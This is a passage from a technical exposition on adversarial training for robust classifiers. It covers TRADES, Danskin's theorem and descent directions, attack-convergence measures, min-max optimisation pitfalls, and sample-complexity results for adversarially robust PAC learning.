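TRADES, which the experiments on sparse attacks used as an alternative to the plain worst-case loss, comes from a different upper bound. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* derives TRADES by first splitting the robust error into the ordinary error and a remainder, here called the boundary error.

Let $R_{\mathrm{nat}}^*$ be the lowest possible ordinary error. Let $S_\phi(f)$ be the expected surrogate loss on the original inputs and $S_\phi^*$ its minimum. For a loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense, with $\phi(0)\ge1$, and for any $\lambda>0$,

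$$R_{01}(f)-R_{\mathrm{nat}}^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(S_\phi(f)-S_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in U(x)}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right).$$

The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error in ordinary classification. For the hinge loss, it is the identity. The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error, because if $f(x)$ has the correct sign but some $f(x')$ doesn't, then $f(x)f(x')\le0$ and the loss is at least $\phi(0)\ge1$.

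Dropping $\psi^{-1}$, which leaves $\lambda$ to balance the two terms, gives the objective

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{x'\in U(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The adversary in this problem does not use the label. It looks for the point whose score disagrees most with the score at $x$. For more than two classes, the paper uses cross-entropy in both terms and moves $\lambda$ outside the maximum:

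$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

PGD has to start from a slightly noisy copy of $x$, because the second loss is at its minimum at $x$ and its gradient there is zero. The paper describes the extension to several classes as a heuristic, so the theorem does not cover the objective people normally train with.

The theorem also does not establish adversarial consistency, because its left-hand side compares the robust error with the best ordinary error, which may be far below the best robust error. In the paper's example, inputs are uniform on an interval and the label alternates between stripes of width $\epsilon$. The best ordinary classifier has an ordinary error of 0 and a robust error of 1, while a constant classifier has one half for both. Minimising the TRADES objective leads towards the first classifier as $\lambda$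 grows and towards the constant one as $\lambda$ shrinks, so the result depends on choosing $\lambda$ well.

TRADES can avoid the failure in the ball example. With the logistic loss and $\lambda=1$, a constant score of 1.45 gives a total of 1.05. (Using natural logarithms only rescales the objective.) Any function that takes both signs on the ball gives at least $2\log2=1.39$, so minimising the objective gives a constant label and the best robust error. At $\lambda\ge4$ the best score is zero, and the functions $f_n$ again approach the minimum with a robust error of 1. This calculation applies only to the two-class formula.

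The paper also proves that the upper bound is tight, meaning that the two sides nearly agree for some distribution, function and $\lambda$. The bound can still be loose on real data. For a network trained with $\lambda=2$ to separate the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, the robust error under PGD was 0.57% and the estimated bound was about 1.24%.

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ had a large effect. The table gives accuracy in percent for a medium-sized network, with PGD as the attack.

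| $1/\lambda$ | Original images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

A larger network with $1/\lambda=6$ had 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Robey and colleagues later tested smaller networks and did not find this advantage: with early stopping, TRADES and ordinary PGD training performed almost equally well.

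## Does a gradient step at the worst perturbation reduce the worst-case loss?

After the attack returns a perturbed input $x'$, the training loop takes a descent step in $\theta$ with $x'$ held constant. But the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$, so the step may change it. The usual justification for ignoring this dependence is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s.

### Danskin's theorem

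For a single example, let $g(\theta,x')=\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)$ be the loss at $x'$, and let $F(\theta)=\max_{x'\in U(x)}g(\theta,x')$ be the worst-case loss. Suppose that $U(x)$ is closed and bounded, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $x'$, and that this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $x'$ together. Let $X^*(\theta)$ be the set of all maximisers. Then $F$ has a slope in every direction $d$, and

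$$F'(\theta;d)=\max_{x^*\in X^*(\theta)}\;d\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,x^*).$$

This slope is one-sided, so it describes how $F$ changes when $\theta$ moves along $d$, not against it. If the maximiser $x^*$ is unique, $F$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and $\nabla F(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,x^*)$.

For example, let $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. At $\theta=0.6$ the only maximiser is $\delta=0.6$. The worst-case loss near this point is $\theta^2/2$, which has slope 0.6 at $\theta=0.6$. Differentiating $g$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ at 0.6 gives the same slope. The slopes match because, although the maximiser moves as $\theta$ changes, $g$ is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so a small change in $\delta$ barely affects the loss.

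Maini and colleagues state the theorem as this equality of gradients. They add that it does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly. The equality also requires all maximisers to give the same gradient, which is guaranteed only when there is a single maximiser.

### Several worst perturbations

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion, stated as a corollary, that if $x^*$ is any maximiser and its gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,x^*)$ is not zero, then a small enough step against that gradient reduces the worst-case loss. Their proof takes the direction $d$ to be the gradient itself. Danskin's formula then gives a slope of at least $\|d\|_2^2$, so the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and they conclude that it falls in the opposite direction.

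That last step holds for differentiable functions, but a maximum of several functions can increase in both directions from a point. Cevher's lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023) give a simple example. Let $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so $F(\theta)=|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of $1$, but moving $\theta$ in either direction from zero increases $|\theta|$.

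In that case no step could have helped, because zero is already the minimum. The corollary can also fail where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations are equally bad and their losses have parameter gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. The table shows how a step of size $\eta$ changes each loss when both are linear in $\theta$.

| Step against | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
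| First gradient, $(1,0)$ | $-\eta$ | $+2\eta$ | $+2\eta$ |
| Second gradient, $(-2,1)$ | $+2\eta$ | $-5\eta$ | $+2\eta$ |
| Their average, $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ | $+0.5\eta$ | $-1.5\eta$ | $+0.5\eta$ |
| Shortest combination, $(0.1,\,0.3)$ | $-0.1\eta$ | $-0.1\eta$ | $-0.1\eta$ |

A step against either gradient reduces that gradient's loss and raises the other. The last row uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. With weight $\lambda$ on the first gradient, the average is $(3\lambda-2,\,1-\lambda)$, and its squared length is $10\lambda^2-14\lambda+5$. This is smallest at $\lambda=0.7$, where the average is $(0.1,\,0.3)$.

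If the shortest combination $v$ is nonzero, a small step against it reduces the loss at every maximiser, however many there are. This is because if some maximiser's gradient $a$ had $a\cdot v<\|v\|_2^2$, shifting a little weight towards $a$ would give a shorter combination. So every maximiser's gradient satisfies $a\cdot v\ge\|v\|_2^2>0$. The steepest descent direction for $F$ is also that of $-v$. If $v=0$, as in Cevher's example, no direction reduces the worst-case loss to first order.

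*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. It shows that a gradient step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

Exact ties of this kind are rare. Under Danskin's conditions $F$ is differentiable at almost every $\theta$, and at such a point all maximisers have the same gradient. But training uses steps of finite size, so near-ties matter too. If the first loss in the example is higher by 0.1, a step against its gradient reduces the worst-case loss only when $\eta<0.05$. Training also tends to produce near-ties, because lowering the highest loss brings it level with the next highest. Mądry and colleagues found maxima of similar loss around a single image that were about as far apart as random points in the box. The harm depends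 on how strongly the gradients at these maxima conflict.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest combination into a training algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts DDi to text and describes it as follows:

1. Find $M$ adversarial examples for every example in the batch.
2. For each $m$ from 1 to $M$, average the parameter gradients at the $m$-th adversarial example of every item in the batch.
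3. Find the weights, non-negative and adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of these $M$ gradients as short as possible.
4. Scale the result to length 1 and take a step against it.

A batch has many more joint maximisers than $M$. The adversary can pick a maximiser for each example separately, so 128 images with ten maximisers each have $10^{128}$ joint ones, and the algorithm uses only ten. Leaving out the rest can make the direction wrong. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and the gradients at the two worst perturbations are 2 and $-1$ for one image and $-1$ and 2 for another. Averaging the two images' first gradients gives 0.5, as does averaging their second gradients, so the algorithm reduces the parameter. For each image, this raises the loss at the perturbation with gradient $-1$, and therefore the worst-case loss.

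On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training with DDi was more stable than training with PGD and increased robustness faster early on. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using the mean and variance of the current batch. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem does not cover these networks, because ReLUs have kinks and because batch normalisation makes each image's loss depend on the other images in the batch, so the inner maximisation no longer splits into one problem per image.

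### Why training can work without descent at every step

Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-gradient example suggests a reason. Suppose both losses start at zero and each step, of size 0.1, goes against the gradient of whichever loss is higher. The first step raises the worst-case loss to 0.2 by increasing the second loss, so the next step uses the second gradient, and later steps keep switching between the two. After ten steps, seven have used the first gradient and three the second. The parameters are then at $(-0.1,\,-0.3)$, where both losses are $-0.1$. Ten steps of the same size against the shortest combination lead to the same point, but the worst-case loss falls at every step. In this example, switching between single maximisers gives the right weights, 0.7 and 0.3, on average.

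When the loss is convex in $\theta$, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of $F$. This follows from a convex version of Danskin's theorem, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on. A subgradient is the slope of a linear function that touches $F$ at $\theta$ and never exceeds $F$. A small enough step in the direction opposite to the subgradient brings $\theta$ closer to every point with a lower worst-case loss, even if the step raises the worst-case loss. In the example, the first step raises the worst-case loss by 0.2 but shortens the distance to the better point $(-1,\,-3)$ from 3.16 to 3.13.

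The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex in this sense, and Feng and Paudice analyse gradient descent on it for any constant step size. The loss of a deep network is not convex in $\theta$, so the argument about distances does not apply. However, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that training reaches a small worst-case loss when the network is wide enough.

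### When the attack misses the maximum

On a network, the attack may return a point that isn't a maximiser. Liang and colleagues emphasise that even the version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth losses needs at least one optimal solution of the inner problem, and that the direction computed from a suboptimal point can be zero. For example, let $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta^2$, with $\theta>0$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. The maximisers are $\delta=\pm1$ and the worst-case loss is $\theta$, so training should reduce $\theta$. At $\delta=0$ the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ there is $\delta^2=0$, so training stops too. Starting the attack from a random point avoids this particular failure.

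With ReLUs, even a nearly perfect attack can give a gradient with the wrong sign. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so consider the loss $\theta/2-|x'-\theta|$, plus a constant to keep it positive. If $U(x)$ contains the point $x'=\theta$, the loss is highest there, and the worst-case loss has a slope of $+0.5$ in $\theta$. An attack that stops at $x'=\theta-0.001$ gets within 0.001 of the maximum loss, but its parameter gradient is $-0.5$. A gradient descent step therefore increases $\theta$, which increases the worst-case loss.

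Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their network violates the theorem's assumptions, because ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, have kinks. They argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never encounter one. But in this example the loss is highest at a kink for every value of $\theta$, and a good attack always ends up next to it.

They also address the case where PGD finds only a local maximum. One can restrict the adversary to a smaller set on which that point is the global maximum, and apply the theorem there. The step then reduces the loss at the perturbation PGD found, if this maximum is unique. It may still raise the loss elsewhere in $U(x)$.

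The main evidence in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" is empirical. The loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This shows that adversarial training reduces the loss at the perturbations that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### A measure of convergence for the attack

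Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how close an attack has come to solving the inner problem. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the largest further increase in loss that a linear approximation at $x'$ predicts within the permitted set. For an $\ell_\infty$ box around $x$ it has a closed form:

$$c(x')=\max_{z\in U(x)}(z-x')\cdot\nabla_{x'}g(\theta,x')=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_{x'}g(\theta,x')\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot\nabla_{x'}g(\theta,x').$$

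Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$, the attack has moved the input by $(0.1,\,0.05)$, and the gradient there is $(3,-1)$. Then $c=0.1\times4-(0.3-0.05)=0.15$. The first coordinate is already at the best end of its range, and moving the second from $0.05$ to $-0.1$ would increase the loss by 0.15 to first order.

The measure $c$ is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every coordinate with a nonzero gradient is already at the limit of its range in the gradient's direction. When the loss is smooth, a global maximum therefore has $c=0$, but so do other points. In the example $\theta\delta^2$, the unperturbed input has $c=0$ although its loss is the lowest possible. A very confident network can also have a tiny input gradient, which makes $c$ small even when the attack has failed.

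In their experiments, FOSC tracked the strength of the attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy. They also trained networks against 20-step PGD with different step sizes. The networks trained with steps of $\epsilon/2$ or $\epsilon/4$ were the most robust, and their FOSC values were more concentrated near zero. The loss values hardly differed between step sizes. With steps of $\epsilon/6$, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to robustness.

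### Convergence with an approximate attack

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges, up to an error, if every attack reaches $c\le\delta$. They assume that the gradients of the loss vary smoothly, with constants $L_{\theta\theta}$, $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_{x\theta}$, and that the gradient computed on a batch has variance at most $\sigma^2$. They also assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the box, so that it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. Let $\hat F$ be the average worst-case loss on the training set and $\Delta$ the amount by which it starts above its minimum. With a suitable step size and a large enough number of steps $T$,

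$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\hat F(\theta_t)\|_2^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{L\Delta/T}\;+\;2\delta\,L_{\theta x}^2/\mu,\qquad L=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\mu}.$$

The first term vanishes as training continues, but the second depends only on the quality of the attack. If $L_{\theta x}=\mu=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the typical gradient length never falls below about 0.14. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a low loss, because $\hat F$ can have poor local minima.

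Strong concavity removes both problems described above. It makes the maximiser unique, so Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. It also ensures that an attack with $c\le\delta$ finds a point within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the maximiser, so the parameter gradient is wrong by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$.

The assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input is false for the networks that people normally train. On any region where a ReLU network is linear, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so it cannot be strongly concave. This is true even of a linear classifier. Mądry and colleagues also found that, in their networks, the loss dipped in the middle of the line between two maxima, which a concave function cannot do. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues, but there the concavity comes from a penalty on distance, which is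 absent when the perturbation has a hard size limit instead.

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves a similar theorem with the same first term, in which the error reflects the adversary's finite number of iterations. It also allows the adversary's gradient updates to be inexact.

### Strong attacks early in training

The theorem gives a better bound when $\delta$ is smaller, which favours strong attacks throughout training. Wang and colleagues found that weaker attacks can be better at the start. During PGD training, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD solved the inner problem most easily early on. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust. PGD also converged better later in training, with over 35% of FOSC values between 0 and 0.1, compared with under 30% when they used PGD throughout.

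They then built dynamic training, a schedule that gradually strengthens the attack. PGD stops perturbing an example once its FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold declines linearly from 0.5 to zero, reaching zero at epoch 100 on CIFAR-10. They compared this schedule with ordinary PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method that increases the number of PGD steps over time. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. The attack in the last column, C&W, takes 30 PGD steps on a margin-based loss.

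| Network | Training | Original images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.4 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| Wide residual | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide residual | Curriculum | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Wide residual | Dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

The lowest accuracy in each row is 0.9 points higher with dynamic training than with PGD training on the small network, and 1.5 points higher on the large one. These gains are modest and tended to shrink when Wang and colleagues trained with $\epsilon=2/255$. On the small network, accuracy on original images rose by much more, from 66.3% to 72.2%.

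Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples early in training may keep a network from learning useful features. This is consistent with Danskin's theorem, which concerns the direction that reduces the worst-case loss at the current parameters. Following that direction from the start of training need not lead to the best network.

### Treating the attack as the opponent

One can use the loss that the attack finds as the training objective, rather than treat the attack as a poor approximation to the maximum. In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) assume that the adversary runs every algorithm in a fixed set and keeps the result with the highest loss. Several random starts of the same attack count as several algorithms. The trainer minimises the expected loss at the point the adversary returns.

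If an attack $A$ returns the point $A(\theta)$, changing $\theta$ affects the loss both directly and by moving that point:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,g(\theta,A(\theta))=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,A(\theta))+DA(\theta)\,\nabla_{x'}g(\theta,A(\theta)).$$

Here $DA(\theta)$ contains the derivatives of the returned point with respect to the parameters. Ordinary adversarial training drops the second term. This leaves the gradient unchanged at an exact maximum inside $U(x)$, where $\nabla_{x'}g=0$, but not in general. Suppose again that $g(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, and that the attack takes one gradient step of size $\tfrac12$ from $\delta=0$, so that it returns $\delta=\theta/2$. At $\theta=1$, the loss at the returned point has a slope of 0.75. Holding $\delta$ constant gives 0.5, while the slope of the true worst-case loss is 1. According to Fiez and colleagues, computing the full gradient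 takes at most twice as much computation as evaluating the loss, including the attack.

They assume that the loss is bounded and smooth, and that the attack's output and the derivatives of that output change gradually with $\theta$. Adding a large enough quadratic function then makes the objective convex, and stochastic gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point. For an accuracy of $\tau$, this means a point very close to another where the objective has a subgradient of length at most $\tau$. The definition refers to a nearby point because the slope of a function like $|\theta|$ is $\pm1$ however close $\theta$ is to the minimum. The number of steps grows like $1/\tau^4$, so halving $\tau$ takes 16 times as many. A smoothed version of the objective falls almost steadily in expectation, which rules out endless cycles.

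Multi-step gradient ascent is smooth in this sense, with or without acceleration. The usual PGD for $\ell_\infty$ sets is not, because it uses the sign of each gradient coordinate, which jumps when the coordinate passes through zero. The bound on the number of training steps can also become very large for long attacks. If the input gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, each ascent step of size $\alpha$ can amplify a small difference by a factor of up to $1+\alpha L$. With $\alpha L=0.1$ and 40 steps, the total factor can reach about 45. The bound contains at least the fourth power of this factor, which is about 4 million.

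The guarantee covers only the chosen attacks, so a network can be at a stationary point of this objective and still have a much higher loss at a perturbation that those attacks all miss.

### How hard is the general min-max problem?

Fiez and colleagues turned to this weaker objective because the full problem is hard. Even with only one possible $\theta$, solving the min-max problem means solving the inner maximisation, which is NP-hard in the worst case. They describe it as an open question which notion of optimality one can compute efficiently when the loss is neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in the input.

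Simultaneous gradient steps can move away from the solution even on an easy min-max problem. Suppose the trainer minimises $\theta\delta$ over $\theta$ and the adversary maximises it over $\delta$, with no limits on either variable, and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time. The solution is $(0,0)$, but every step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance grows by 64% after 100 steps. Adversarial training avoids this particular failure by running a fresh attack before each step in $\theta$.

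Even against a fresh attack, training can fail to converge if the trainer responds too strongly. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a version in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this may never converge, even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features, and their experiments show the same. Yet the game they analyse has a unique equilibrium without randomisation, and its classifier is provably robust. Alternating best responses also fail to converge in the game $\theta\delta$, with both variables between $-1$ and 1. If $\delta=1$, the trainer's best response is $\theta=-1$, to which the adversary replies with $\delta=-1$. The trainer then switches to $\theta=1$, and the adversary returns to $\delta=1$, restarting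 the cycle. With gradient steps of size 0.1 against a fresh attack, $\theta$ would instead end up within 0.1 of zero and stay there.

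## What can be guaranteed with an exact adversary, and what with an approximate one?

The convergence results so far concern the loss on training examples. Whether a trained classifier also resists attacks on new inputs depends on the amount of data and on what the trainer knows about the perturbation set $U$. The trainer may know $U$ completely, be able to query an exact adversary without knowing $U$, or have only an approximate attack.

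Learning theorists treat these questions as problems in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A method robustly learns a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, if, for any positive $\tau$ and $\delta$, there is a sample size $n$ at which it returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose robust error is at most $\tau$ above the lowest in the class. The same $n$ must work for every distribution of the data. In the realisable case, some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The agnostic case drops this assumption. The theorems below, except the one on wide networks, assume two labels and the zero-one loss.

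### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $V$ of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain 1,024 threshold classifiers on 1,024 points, numbered from left to right along a line, where the $i$-th classifier labels points 1 to $i$ positive and the rest negative. Point 500 can receive either label, so $V$ is at least 1. But no classifier labels one point negative and a point further right positive, so no two points can be labelled in every possible way, and $V$ is 1.

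The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every learner in the following game. In each round the opponent shows the learner a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals the true label. At least one classifier in the class must fit all the revealed labels. With the 1,024 thresholds, the opponent starts with point 513, which half of them label positive, and reveals whichever label the learner did not predict. That leaves 512 thresholds, which the opponent can halve nine more times, forcing ten mistakes in total. A learner who always predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so $L = 10$.

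If the threshold can be any real number, $V$ is still 1 but $L$ is infinite, because the opponent can keep halving forever. A finite class of $N$ classifiers has $L\le\log_2N$. For thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers, $L$ is therefore at most 32, and for a network with a million 32-bit parameters it is at most 32 million.

| Access to $U$ | Condition on the class | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
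| $U$ is known | Finite VC dimension is enough | Every point of $U(x)$ |
| Perfect attack oracle | Finite Littlestone dimension is necessary and sufficient | Every point of $U(x)$ |
| Imperfect attack | Finite Littlestone dimension is enough in the realisable case | Points that the same attack returns in future |

### Exact training within the class can fail

Suppose the trainer knows $U$ and can find the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training set. This is adversarial training with the true zero-one loss, an exact adversary and an exact outer minimisation. In ordinary learning, minimising the training error works for every class of finite VC dimension $V$. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the robust version can fail even when $V=1$, as can every other "proper" method,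 meaning one that must return a member of the class.

The construction for a sample of ten examples starts with 30 positive inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each choice of ten inputs defines a classifier that labels one point in each chosen input's perturbation set negative and everything else positive. These negative points are the classifier's weak spots, and no two classifiers share one. The VC dimension is 1 because two weak spots of the same classifier always receive equal labels, and weak spots of different classifiers are never both negative.

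The target is now one of the classifiers, chosen at random, and the data is uniform on the 20 inputs where it has no weak spot, so its robust error is zero. From ten examples, the trainer can find a classifier with no weak spots at the inputs in the sample, so its robust training error is also zero. All ten of this classifier's weak spots are at unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs can occur in the test data, but the trainer can't tell which ones from the sample. On average, at least five of the ten weak spots are therefore at inputs that can occur, so the expected robust error is at least $5/20$, or 25%.

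A larger sample would solve this particular problem. But Montasser and colleagues repeat the construction with $3n$ inputs for every sample size $n$ and combine the results into a single class, still with $V=1$, that no amount of data lets a proper method learn robustly. For any proper method and any $n$, there is a realisable distribution on which the method's robust error exceeds $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$.

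Exact training within the class can fail completely only when the perturbation sets have no common limit on their size. If every $U(x)$ has at most $k$ points, it succeeds with about $V\log k/\tau$ examples, up to further logarithmic factors, and proper methods sometimes cannot avoid the factor $\log k$. Digital images have finitely many perturbations, but this factor can still be large. A CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions at $\epsilon=8/255$, which makes $\log_2 k$ about 12,600.

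### Voting removes the weak spots

A majority vote of any three classifiers in the example is correct on every perturbation of every input, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. The vote is not in the class, so a method that returns it is "improper".

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that when $U$ is known, an improper method that uses voting can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. Finite VC dimension is not necessary, however. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that even a class of infinite VC dimension is easy to learn robustly if $U(x)$ is the whole input space, because only constant classifiers can then be robust and the learner just has to choose a label.

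The 2019 method used boosting, which trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. In the realisable case it needs about $VV^*/\tau$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $V^*$ is the dual VC dimension, obtained by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers $V^*$ is about as large as $V$, but in general it can reach $2^{V+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $V=10$.

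Two papers removed this exponential dependence in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced boosting with bagging, which trains each voter independently on a random resample of the data. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same bound with a different resampling scheme and also settled the agnostic case. Up to constant factors, the number of examples that suffices is

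$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau}\ \text{ in the realisable case},\qquad \frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}\ \text{ in the agnostic case}.$$

Ordinary PAC learning has the same bounds, and no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

To prove the realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri take every subset of the $n$ training examples, find a classifier in the class that is robustly correct on that subset, and let all $2^n$ classifiers vote. To estimate the error on new data, they leave out each example in turn and count only the votes of classifiers trained without it. Suppose this vote fails on $q$ of the left-out examples, and let $z_i$ be a permitted perturbation of the $i$-th such example at which it fails.

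1. At least half of the classifiers trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$. They make up at least a quarter of all the classifiers.
2. By counting errors, at least $1/16$ of all the classifiers are therefore wrong at $q/5$ or more of the points $z_i$.
3. A class of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most $(eq/V)^V$ patterns of errors on $q$ points, if $q\ge V$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a share $\tfrac1{16}(eq/V)^{-V}$ of the subsets.
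4. A classifier trained on example $i$ is correct at $z_i$, since $z_i$ is in that example's perturbation set. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 together give $2^{q/5}\le16\,(eq/V)^V$, which is false for $q\ge60V$. The vote therefore fails on at most $60V$ of the $n$ left-out examples, and its expected robust error on a new example is at most $60V/n$. For $V=1$ and 6,000 examples, this bound is 1%.

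Voting helps because the adversary has to fool most of the classifiers with a single perturbation. Montasser describes this as exchanging a maximum and an average. As the sample grows, the share of trained classifiers that a single perturbation can fool shrinks for most inputs, but the average robust error need not shrink, because it lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each classifier.

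Training $2^n$ classifiers is infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's method needs on the order of $V^*+\log(1/\delta)$ training runs, which can be done in parallel. In general, the number cannot be much smaller. For any sample size, Montasser constructs a finite collection of classes, each with $V^*=2^{V+1}-1$, such that every method with fewer than $V^*$ runs has robust error above $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$ on at least one of them. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers is enough.

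The bounds concern the worst distribution for a given class of classifiers, so robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning on a particular problem. For two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions, Schmidt and colleagues had shown that ordinary learning can succeed with a number of examples that does not depend on $d$, while robust learning needs at least about $\sqrt d/\log d$. This is consistent with the new bounds, which allow about $d$ examples in both cases because linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$.

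Each training run must also solve both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation exactly, as in the generalisation bound for $\ell_0$ attacks. In practice, adversarial training solves neither exactly. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest voting among adversarially trained networks as a possible remedy for robust overfitting, but leave this for future work.

### CycleRobust

A trainer who does not know $U$ may still have access to an exact adversary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, define a perfect attack oracle that takes any classifier and any labelled example $(x,y)$, and either confirms that the classifier is right on all of $U(x)$ or returns a point of $U(x)$ where it is wrong. An exact verifier for $U$ that also returns counterexamples would be such an oracle. The trainer can handle several perturbation sets at once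 by querying one oracle for each.

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, resembles ordinary adversarial training. It needs an online learner that changes its classifier only after a mistake and makes at most $L$ mistakes on any sequence of labels that some member of the class fits. In the realisable case it works like this:

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the training examples in order and query the oracle about the current classifier on each.
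3. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified point $z$, give $z$ to the online learner with the original label $y$, and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Repeat the pass over the training set until the oracle confirms every example without a single update.

Every point the oracle returns is a mistake in the online game, and the classifier with zero robust error fits all the labels. The algorithm therefore makes at most $L$ updates and on the order of $nL$ oracle calls. For the 1,024 thresholds, it stops after at most 11 passes, because at most ten updates are possible and every pass before the last makes at least one.

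The final classifier also works on new data, because it depends on at most $L$ of the training examples. If one ran the algorithm on only the examples that caused an update, it would return the same classifier. The other examples therefore act almost like a test set that the classifier has already passed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for $n>2L$,

$$R_{01}\;\le\;\frac{2}{n-2L}\Big(L\log4+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

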